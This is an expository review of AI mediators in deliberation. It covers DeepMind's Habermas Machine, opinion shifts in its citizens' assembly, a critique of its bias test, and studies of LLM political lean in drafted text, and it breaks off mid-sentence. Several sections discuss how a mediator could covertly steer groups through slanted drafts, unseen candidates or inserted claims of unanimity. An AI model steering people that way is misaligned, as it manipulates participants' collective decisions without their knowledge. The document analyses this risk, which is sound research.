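# Political slant and hidden steering by AI mediators in group deliberation

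## How an AI mediator turns opinions into a group statement

An AI mediator is a language model that turns several people's opinions into a shared statement or summary, or that guides their discussion. The idea grew out of deliberative democracy, a school of political theory which holds that collective decisions should rest on public reasoning among equals. The best-known way to put this theory into practice is the citizens' assembly, a small panel chosen by lot to resemble the population, which meets to discuss a public question. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and can include only a limited number of people. A language model can turn many written opinions into a common text within seconds, so researchers have begun to use it for work that human facilitators used to do. But whoever writes the common text has some influence over what the group agrees to, and a language model may have a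 political lean. Such mediators could therefore move groups toward positions that come from the model and not from the members.

Mediating models do four jobs. The most studied is drafting a statement that the members of a group can jointly accept, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does. Another is summarizing many contributions. The usual example is Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. *Agora* (2026), a paper about a tool for teaching consensus-finding, describes work on using language models to cluster and summarize what Polis users write. It also describes worries about bias and misrepresentation.

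In facilitation, the AI can intervene while people are talking. In the experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a language model monitored a dispute between a buyer and a seller and could step in, while other pairs had a crowdworker as mediator or no mediator. In editing, the AI works on the messages people send each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive political chat an assistant that suggested changes to messages before they were sent, which the user could accept, modify or ignore. These users' partners reported better conversations, and policy positions did not change.

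A chatbot can also prepare people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), this preparation raised the measured quality of later discussion by about 0.3 standard deviations across 391 small groups. That chatbot does none of the four jobs because it never handles the group's text.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

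In each round, a group of about five people considers a yes-or-no question about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to each other directly. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A generative model uses these opinions to write 16 candidate group statements. A second model, the personalized reward model, then takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and scores how much that member is likely to agree with the statement. With five members and 16 statements, it makes 80 predictions. Ranking the statements by each member's scores gives that member's predicted ballot.

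The Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots, turns the five predicted ballots into one winner. For every pair of candidates, it counts how many voters rank one above the other. A candidate that wins all its head-to-head contests wins the election. If the contests form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the rule compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the strength of its narrowest victory, and A finishes ahead of B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. DeepMind chose the method because near-identical candidates do not split the vote under it, which matters when one model has written all of them.

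The election so far is simulated, and no member has voted yet. The machine repeats the simulation with new candidate statements each time, so that the members have several winners to consider. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at four. The members rate these statements for agreement and quality and rank them, and the Schulze method is used again to pick a winner from their actual rankings.

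Each member then writes a private critique of the winner. The model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised statements, through the same process of sampling and simulated voting. The members rank those too, then choose between the initial winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes. In three cohorts, members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time.

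Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups to test whether people like a revised text simply because they have put work into it. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Members still ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, so the critiques seem to change the text in a way that members value.

### How the models learned the task

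A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it hasn't yet been trained to answer questions or decline them. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the output its developers want. Reward modelling uses people's ratings or choices to train a model to predict how they would rate a new text. Post-training means all training after pretraining. In a commercial chatbot, it also includes training the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests, hedge on others and give answers that human raters prefer. This often involves reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn higher scores.

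Both components of the Habermas Machine started as versions of Chinchilla, a pretrained DeepMind model from 2022. The team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter generative model on group statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. That data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, discussing 1,630 questions.

The team trained the reward model, which is far smaller at 1.4 billion parameters, on participants' rankings. They broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning choices into scores. If one statement scores *a* for a person and another scores *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

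The machine writes ordinary drafts and then selects among them. Its generative model was not trained with reinforcement learning to write popular text. The design comes from an earlier system, built on the same base model, that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election used to select a draft contributed most to high endorsement.

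The Habermas Machine never went through the general training of a chat assistant, so findings about the political lean of chatbots do not automatically apply to it. Likewise, finding no slant in the Habermas Machine would not show that a mediator made by prompting a chatbot is neutral. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention this option, and it is probably the one most builders would now choose. Chooi and colleagues suggest that a base model, which has only been pretrained, might write more neutral drafts, citing evidence that such models seem more politically moderate than post-trained ones.

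There is decent evidence that the drafts depend on what people write. For some statements, Bakker and colleagues left one or two members' opinions out of the input without telling them, then had everybody rate the results. The members whose opinions were missing agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, although they rated the quality of the text about the same. That gap would not appear if the model produced generically agreeable prose whatever the group had written. The result does not rule out a model that follows its input closely and still leans a little to one side.

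### The comparison with human mediators

The main result comes from 75 groups of six. In each group, DeepMind picked one member at random to serve as the human mediator. The other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human in every round, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The 56% is a share of preferences, but *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports it as a share of participants.

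The AI's win was modest, and the human mediators it beat were ordinary participants, not professionals. They were trained for the task and promised a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, so McLaughlin (2026) goes too far in *AI and Mediation* by calling them untrained volunteers. But McLaughlin is right that, as of March 2026, no study had compared an AI system with a trained, professional mediator on any task, and that summarizing opinions is different from mediating a dispute.

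The contest also left out the critique phase, so neither side could revise. The machine wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affects ratings, but the machine still led in endorsement when Tessler and colleagues controlled for this.

In addition, 155 outside raters judged the statements. They found the machine's texts clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority view, and less likely to represent the writer's personal opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The finding about personal opinion needs caution when applied to steering, because it measures whether a text looks impartial to a reader, and a well-written text can look impartial and still favor one side.

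### Where a tilt could enter

Text tilt is the difference between the position a model's text expresses and the position of the opinions the model was given. A randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues shows how ordinary it can look. The question was whether to lower speed limits. One participant said yes, citing pollution and road deaths. Another was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. A third thought the limits were mainly fine and liked the reductions near schools. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

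Two of the three participants had asked for some limit to be lowered, but the statement, which reads like a sensible compromise, includes no reduction. It also includes education, which nobody had brought up. A single statement can't establish that this or any other model has a consistent lean, but it does show how a draft can shift toward the status quo while keeping a good part of everyone's reasoning.

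Political slant can first enter through the question. DeepMind had Chinchilla generate 10,000 questions from 175 that the researchers had written, then vetted them down to about 5,500. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that this lets the system define the political agenda. That seems a bit strong, since people wrote the original questions and vetted the generated ones, and an organizer who brings her own question doesn't need the model for this step. Whoever chooses the topic and wording still frames the discussion before anyone has written an opinion.

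Slant can enter most obviously through the generative model. If its training has made one sort of compromise more probable than another, all 16 candidate statements may share that slant, and the election can only choose among them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism for making the candidates diverse beyond a check for exact duplicates. The fine-tuning data could carry a slant too. Bakker and colleagues deliberately filtered their examples by quality rather than agreement to keep a range of stances, but they warn that raters may give higher quality scores to statements they agree with. In that case, the political views of the British crowdworkers would influence which statements the model learned to imitate.

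The mediator then predicts each member's ballot, and these predictions can be less accurate for some members than others, for instance those who write in non-standard English. The aggregation rule determines how much weight a minority gets against a majority. Both steps can favour one side even when the set of candidate statements is balanced. Members can partly correct a slanted draft by critiquing it, but the same generative model that wrote the draft also writes the revision.

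The other three jobs involve no simulated election and often no vote. A summary may reach readers without any contributor having approved it. When an AI edits a message, the sender can reject its suggestions, as in the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, but the suggestions can still be slanted. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several families introduce directional biases when they draft or improve texts on contested topics.

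### Tilt, drift, convergence and steering

A tilt in the mediator's text is different from a shift in the group's opinions, because a tilted text may not change anyone's mind and a group may change its mind for good reasons. In an invented example, five neighbours discuss closing their street to cars. On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), their views are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which average 4. The mediator's draft recommends closure with exemptions for deliveries, which is roughly a 5, so the draft has a text tilt of about one point.

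Suppose the five neighbours start at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If they all end at 4, they have converged without opinion drift, because their disagreement has gone and their average hasn't changed. If they end at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, everyone has moved one point toward closure but they disagree as much as before, so there is drift without convergence. If they all end at 5, both have happened. The Habermas Machine's groups ended less divided than they began, which shows that they converged but not whether their average opinion drifted.

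To say that a mediator steered a group is to say that it caused the outcome. If the neighbours all end at 5 because one of them described a child's near miss with a van, and the draft reported this accurately, then a participant persuaded them and the mediator only passed on the reason. If the same five people would have stayed at an average of 4 after reading an untilted draft, the extra point is steering, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering can also occur without changing anyone's mind. The neighbours might keep their original views and still adopt a closure plan because every draft on the ballot proposed some version of closure.

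Participants would have a hard time noticing if an AI mediator steered them. In the Habermas Machine's procedure the opinions are private, so a member can compare a draft with her own view but not with the other four. In the first stage alone, the model generates 16 candidates for each of the four statements it shows the group, so 60 of the 64 are never seen. Other compromises may never be drafted because the model is unlikely to write them, and a participant can't miss a compromise she has never seen. If all four statements lean the same way, ranking them honestly will at best find the one that leans least. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular viewpoint. That is reassuring about the experience of taking part, but people steered by a narrow set of drafts would probably give the same answer.

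## How opinions moved in the Habermas Machine experiments

DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people would endorse, not to change their minds, but many participants changed their minds anyway. Tessler and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with a position statement, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after a session of three discussions. From these ratings they calculated a group agreement index, the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

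The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three cohorts (349 groups in total), or by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

The index can't separate convergence from drift. The five neighbours in the earlier example start at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on closing their street. Two are against, two are for and one is neutral, so the index is 0. If they all end at 4, they no longer disagree, but the index is still 0 because they are all neutral. If each of them moves one point toward closure, the index rises to 40, although they are as far apart as before.

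Other results suggest that at least some of the change was real convergence. The more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later rating followed the other members' initial ratings. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of discussions and not changing in 60.3%, but in two-thirds of discussions they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Tessler and colleagues conclude that finding a good common statement let people shift. That may be right, though people already inclined to move would probably also endorse the statement more.

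### Comparisons with other kinds of group

To test whether participants were simply responding to each other's views, Tessler and colleagues had another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rate one another's opinions without any group statement. Their agreement index barely changed, falling by half a point, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

So reading four other opinions was not enough to bring people together. But these groups also had no critique phase, so participants wrote less and never had a shared text to critique. The comparison also does little to detect steering, because a faithful mediator and a slanted one could both do better than no mediator. The flat index also doesn't prove that opinions stayed the same. If everyone moved a little toward yes, the index would rise in groups with a yes majority and fall in groups with a no majority, and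 the two changes could cancel out.

In an exploratory analysis of the contest with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that the human's statement won. *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the study's supplementary materials, reports that the machine raised group agreement about as much as the human mediators did. This suggests that the convergence comes from having a person or machine write a common statement, rather than from any special power of a language model. The comparison isn't clean, because the groups that preferred the human's statement had also read the machine's.

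### Movement toward the majority

About 77% of the discussions in the three main cohorts began with members on both sides. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Average ratings also moved toward the initial majority's position.

This could happen even if the machine treated both sides fairly. Three people will usually supply more arguments than two, so an accurate statement will include more of the majority's arguments. But the machine could also have overstated the majority's case, so Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight its statements gave to each side. They gave every opinion and statement a position score, which measures how far the text leans toward yes or no, and modelled each statement's score as a weighted average of the minority's and the majority's scores.

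Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the first drafts gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions averaged 1 and the minority's averaged 0, a typical first draft would score 0.71 and a typical revision 0.64. The revised texts gave the minority more weight than its share of members, but the members moved toward the majority. That is hard to explain if people simply move toward the side the text favors.

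Tessler and colleagues also found no sign that groups moved further toward the majority when more of their statements fell on the majority's side (slope 0.058, standard error 0.07, p = 0.37). They infer that the contents of the statements moved people, and that mere exposure to majority-leaning texts did not. But a null result doesn't show that the contents moved people. Members might, for example, have worked out from the statements which side was winning and joined it.

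The weights show that the machine didn't generally silence minorities. But because they are averages over all questions, they can't show whether it treated left-wing and right-wing minorities alike. A machine that gave left-wing minorities a weight of 0.35 and right-wing minorities 0.23 would still average 0.29 if both were equally common.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The virtual citizens' assembly is better suited to detecting a political drift than most of the experiments, because every group discussed the same nine questions. In most of the others, different groups discussed different questions, so a drift on one question could easily be missed. Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, to select 200 UK residents who matched the population on age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region.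 The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony that a full assembly would include.

The table gives the results for seven of them. The last column is a rough reading by the usual standards of British politics.

| Proposal | Before | After | Evidence of a shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree | Strong (p < 0.001) | Left |
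| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% agree | 51% agree | Strong (p < 0.001) | Left |
| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | Marginal (p < 0.05) | Right |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | Marginal (p < 0.05) | Left |
| Set a goal of net zero by 2050 | 75% agree | 80% agree | Marginal (p < 0.05) | Left, weakly |
| Provide universal free childcare from birth | 33% oppose | 41% oppose | Not significant (p = 0.156) | Right |
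| Apply to rejoin the European Union | No change | No change | None | None |

The other two questions were whether to raise the retirement age from 66 to 68 and whether the internet has been a net positive for humanity. Neither was among the five on which Tessler and colleagues found evidence of a common shift.

Four of those five shifts were to the left, including the two with the strongest evidence. On prisons and asylum, the average rating rose by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for a discussion of about 15 minutes. But five shifts are weak evidence of a left-leaning model, since a fair coin comes up heads at least four times out of five about 19% of the time. The left-right labels are also debatable. Net zero by 2050, for example, had been UK law since a Conservative government introduced it in 2019, so agreement with that goal was also agreement with existing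 policy. On national pride, agreement rose by 15 percentage points, as much as it did on prisons.

The analysis was exploratory and covered nine questions, so some allowance for multiple tests is sensible. The usual strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The prison and asylum results are well below that threshold, but the other three, which Tessler and colleagues describe as more marginal, may not meet it.

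All five shifts were also toward yes. Most of the questions proposed some kind of action, so a general shift in favor of action, among the participants or in the machine's drafts, would produce the same pattern without any left-right lean. Childcare is the exception, and it is perhaps the proposal with the most obvious cost.

The pull of the majority might explain the results on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, where most participants agreed from the start. It is a weaker explanation for the results on asylum and national pride. Only 39% supported easier entry for asylum at first, so opponents outnumbered supporters unless more than 22% of the assembly was neutral. National pride started at 42%, so the same is true there unless more than 16% was neutral. The assembly therefore probably moved toward the initially less popular side on both questions. If so, something other than the majority's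 pull must have moved it, possibly the machine or good arguments from participants.

### How the test for bias works

Tessler and colleagues tested whether a bias in the machine had caused the common shifts, using the same position score as in the analysis of minorities. The score depends on text embeddings. An encoder called Sentence-T5 turns any passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, the researchers embedded a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no ("No, I disagree. We should not raise taxes."). The line from one to the other is the position axis, and a text's score is the point on this line where its embedding projects. If *y*, *n* and *x* are the embeddings of the yes, the no and the text, one way to write the score is

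score = (*x* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|²

which gives the plain no a score of 0 and the plain yes a score of 1. The participants' written opinions are a check on the method, since each writer had also rated the position statement. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.64, so the score picks up something real but accounts for only 41% of the variation in the ratings.

The researchers then calculated each group's "agree bias", the fraction of group statements that fell on the yes side of the members' median opinion score. For example, if five opinions score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0.5. If the group saw eight statements and six of them scored above 0.5, its agree bias is 0.75. An agree bias of 0.5 would mean an even split.

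If slanted statements were shifting people's opinions, groups with a higher agree bias should have moved more toward yes. Tessler and colleagues estimated the slope at 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.152. They report no evidence of a link, which they say counts against the claim that the model's bias drove the shifts.

### How much the test could have detected

A slope that isn't significantly different from zero can still be quite different from zero. The rough 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

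0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.07, or about −0.03 to 0.25

The data are compatible with a fairly large effect in the direction a critic would predict, where most of the interval lies, but also with no effect or a very small effect in the opposite direction.

For the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%), which is a slope of 0.20. If the true slope were 0.11, as estimated, the result of a test this precise would not be significant about two times in three.

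The slope is the change in the share of a group moving toward yes when its statements go from all on the no side to all on the yes side. Going from an even split to all yes is half that distance, so at the estimated slope it would move an extra 5 or 6% of members toward yes. At the top of the interval it would move about 12%, roughly the size of the whole shift on asylum.

Tilt, as this score measures it, could explain the entire asylum result only if we assume both the most extreme slant and the largest plausible slope. Even those assumptions would not account for the full 15-point shift on prisons. But the test can't rule out steering of a few points, which would matter in a close decision.

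The test probably understates the true relationship, because the agree bias score is noisy and random error in a predictor flattens the slope. If half of the variation in agree bias were noise, a true slope of 0.40 would show up as 0.20. Some of the noise arises because the score counts sides and ignores distances, so a statement barely above the median counts the same as one far above it. The median is also a debatable standard of fairness. In a group of three mild supporters and two fierce opponents, a fair compromise might well fall on the no side of the median opinion, and the score would record that as a tilt.

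The other feature is more serious. The slope comes from differences between groups, but a bias in the model would presumably affect every group in much the same way. If 80% of the statements on asylum fell on the yes side in every group, and every group then moved 12 points toward yes, all the groups would sit at a single point on a graph of bias against movement, and no one could fit a slope. Comparing questions might still reveal the effect, but there were only nine. The test is therefore worst at finding a constant bias, which is the kind people worry about with a language model.

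A significant slope wouldn't have settled the matter either. If a group's supporters wrote unusually persuasive opinions, those opinions might cause both the statements to lean toward yes and the group to move toward yes.

### What a single axis leaves out

A statement can influence a group even if it is no further toward yes or no than the group's members are. *habermas machine* describes a session from the supplementary materials about whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mainly opposed compulsion, but it added that the government should invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. On the position axis, this statement is a moderate no. The axis doesn't capture the new policy the group was asked to endorse, and it wouldn't capture the omission of an option either.

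Tessler, Evans and colleagues partly concede this in their 2026 follow-up. They call the embedding measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ways of framing a question that go beyond simply combining the original opinions. They still repeat that the bias analysis found no statistical relationship, without discussing how large a relationship would have to be for the analysis to detect it.

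Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the assembly data in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* and had to cut stray text from 29 of the 612 winning statements they examined. One of the 29 recommended sending fewer people to prison and focusing more on rehabilitation. It was followed by a passage, presented as the participants' final comments, which claimed that they had worked well together and that nobody had strongly disagreed with the majority. It's unclear whether members saw such passages. If they did, the claim that their group was united could have encouraged holdouts to give in, and a yes-or-no score can't detect that.

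Dong and colleagues' main result is some evidence against the suspicion that the machine won agreement by being vague, though they did not retest the opinion shifts. They estimated how much simulated readers would disagree about what each statement implied in practice, then looked at the groups that had started out divided. Members were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements, and more likely to be neutral or agree slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have reduced strong support without winning over opponents. The measure of ambiguity is fairly rough, though. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.48 in a separate test on university speech policies.

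*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also reused the Habermas Machine data, but it used only the opinions people wrote at the start, so it does not show how those opinions changed.

### Did bias in the machine cause the shifts?

The article's summary states flatly that the shifts were not attributable to biases in the AI. In the discussion, Tessler and colleagues go further, saying their analyses verified that the statements were not politically slanted. That claim is too strong, because the regression tests whether the statements' slant was associated with the shifts in opinion, not whether the statements were slanted. It also does not rule out a moderate association between slant and opinion shifts.

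The direction of the opinion shifts is better evidence than the regression, however. A machine with a general left-wing lean should not produce a 15-point rise in support for encouraging national pride, or growing opposition to free childcare. It should probably have nudged people toward rejoining the European Union, and it didn't. These results make a crude political bias unlikely, but they don't rule out a lean that varies by topic or one that only works where opinions are weakly held.

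The outside raters' impressions of impartiality are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The raters found the machine's statements no more polarizing than the human mediators'. According to the article's summary, the machine was also perceived as fairer, although these raters saw no difference in fairness.

The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who believe an AI's statements are inherently neutral may examine them less critically. Sætra offers this as a possibility and has no data on it from the assembly. If it's right, the apparent neutrality that raters liked in the machine's texts would also make any slant in them more effective.

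The assembly had no comparison group. Nobody discussed the same nine questions without a mediator, or with statements written by a person. The groups that only read each other's opinions can't serve as a comparison, because they came from a different sample and Tessler and colleagues report only an agreement index for them, which doesn't show the direction in which opinions moved. Deliberation can shift opinion in a common direction without AI, as it has in deliberative polls with human moderators. The experiment measured only the total change, so the 12-point rise in support for easier asylum may have come partly from five minutes of careful writing, partly from other participants' arguments, and partly from how the machine combined those arguments.

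## Whether a model's political lean passes into the text it drafts

Researchers can also test models for slant without a group. Some ask a model for its political opinions to measure its political lean, which is a consistent tendency to favour one side of contested questions, or to favour or resist change. Others give a model a text that a person wrote and check whether the text's position changes, which measures text tilt. If lean reliably passed into text, an organizer could vet a mediator with a political quiz before any group used it.

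### Questionnaires and simulated votes

Most studies of political lean use questionnaires. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 41 models answer 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters, telling each model to answer as a voter. They then placed the models and 60,000 real respondents on a single scale, using principal component analysis to find the scale that best accounts for differences between respondents. Every model fell on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

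The same team also had models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. As legislators, the models spread across most of the gap between the two parties, and some reversed their relative positions between roles. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator but among the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. These reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that each model has a single lean that different tests measure with more or less noise.

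An average can also hide large differences between topics. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing, so a group discussing police powers would learn little from the model's overall score.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared a questionnaire with real ballots. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the right-wing SVP, as earlier research would predict.

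Nine leading models then voted on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, they read only the short summary from the government's official booklet, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these requests, which left eight models. These models now agreed most with parties in the center. They agreed with Die Mitte, a centrist party, 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favored in the referendums (correlation −0.25), but eight models are too few to detect anything except a very strong relationship.

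GPT-5.4's votes matched the public's decision in 97.9% of referendums, but Grok's matched in only 60.4%. Grok voted Yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. To test whether ideology explained the No votes, Barmettler separated the 23 proposals where Yes was the progressive answer from the 17 where it was the conservative one. Grok voted No on 91% of the first group and 94% of the second, and Mistral on 78% and 88%. Barmettler reads this as aversion to change, which seems right because a left- or right-wing voter would have treated the two groups differently. A left-right quiz can miss this lean, and a mediator with it would pull drafts toward the status quo.

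Barmettler's broader description of the models as cautious civil servants is less convincing. It fits Grok and Mistral, but the other six voted Yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals. The models may also have moved to the center because they learned the results from news coverage. Barmettler replies that memorized results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But they would lead it to agree with the parties that usually win, which in Swiss referendums are usually those of the center. Barmettler reports results on votes held after a model's release for two models, but each had only eight such votes, too few to settle the matter.

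It is also not clear that the questionnaire was abstract and the referendums concrete, as Barmettler's explanation requires. One Smartvote question is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is a concrete policy. Whatever the reason, the questionnaire and the referendums still produced different results.

Language also affected how some models voted. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama voted Yes on 65% of proposals in German and 94% in Italian. In an assembly that runs in several languages, the mediator's political lean could therefore vary with the language used.

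### Essays written on request

A mediator has to write, which neither a questionnaire nor a ballot tests. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 templates from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to make 2.49 million writing requests. They ran a large subset of the requests through eight models from late 2024 and used another model to classify each text on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly negative.

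Even with the neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and positive or negative on the other 111. One-sided text is appropriate on some issues, such as domestic violence. But the model also wrote consistently in favor of gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans, while it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with visitors to a political quiz website. The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of them. The models mostly wrote against the death penalty, while the Democratic voters were almost evenly split.

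The requests that specify a position are more relevant to mediation, because a mediator is also told what to express. GPT-4o-mini complied consistently on 167 issues when asked to be positive and 197 when asked to be negative. But the more often it wrote purely positive texts about an issue when no position was specified, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (correlation −0.65). A model's lean can therefore affect its text even when it is told which position to express, at least when it has no human text to stay faithful to.

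### Where in training the lean appears

To find out when lean arises, researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version. Aldahoul and colleagues did this for Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 2022 survey, the Falcon and Qwen base models were close to the center, and Llama was already somewhat to the left. After post-training, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen moved left by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models near zero and post-trained models to their left, though its estimates for the base models were very uncertain.

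That uncertainty matters because a model that answered at random would also land in the center. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises the possibility that post-training is neutral and only makes an existing lean easier to measure, since base models often ignore the question or write incoherently. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model always chose whichever answer came first. The three they kept gave the same answer more than 85% of the time when the options were reversed, so those models weren't simply guessing. Their answers were still a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, and tuning made them much more consistent.

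*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the training data of OLMo 3, a model whose developers have published its data and intermediate versions. In the main pretraining data, documents classified as left-leaning outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the data for supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 to 1 in the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only a few percent of documents at any stage were political.

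The OLMo base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, though more weakly on some issues. Across eight policy areas, its positions correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues infer that the model comes to match its data during pretraining. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the positions in the four pretraining datasets they studied correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would therefore probably match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well.

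*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias of all kinds, not only political, in OLMo 3 through the same stages. Supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the total proportion of bias, to 35.8%. The proportion rose to 46.2% after DPO and to 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last rise is odd if bias comes only from biased examples, because Ceron and colleagues describe the data for that stage as mostly mathematics and code.

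These results fit together if pretraining gives a model a weak political lean and post-training makes that lean stronger and more consistent. A mediator built on a base model, as Chooi and colleagues suggest, might then lean less than a chatbot but would not be neutral. A left lean could arise without anyone intending it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* mentions two possible causes, the cultural norms of the people who rate answers and their guesses about what their employers want.

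### What models do to other people's posts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* contains the most direct test of whether a model's lean passes into the text it drafts, along with a network model and an audit of Grok. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) short texts by people on 13 contested topics. In one task the models improved posts from Twitter, and in the other they turned a one-sentence argument into a post. The researchers instructed them to keep the user's voice and meaning. Each request had three versions, and each model answered every version five times, producing 15 outputs per text.

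The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). For each topic they computed the average embedding of human texts on either side. If *f* is a new text's similarity to the "in favor" average and *a* its similarity to the "against" average, its score is

score = e^(*f*/*T*) / (e^(*f*/*T*) + e^(*a*/*T*))

where *T* controls how sharply the score reacts to a difference between them. A text equally similar to both scores 0.5. The final score is a weighted average from five classifiers, each using a different embedding model, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

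Bias is the output's score minus the input's. One user wrote sarcastically, in a post with a feminist hashtag, that wanting a better world for everyone made her ugly. Her post scored 0.704. Llama's version, about being proud and "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.965, so the bias was 0.261.

A single edit proves little, so Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model for each topic and language model:

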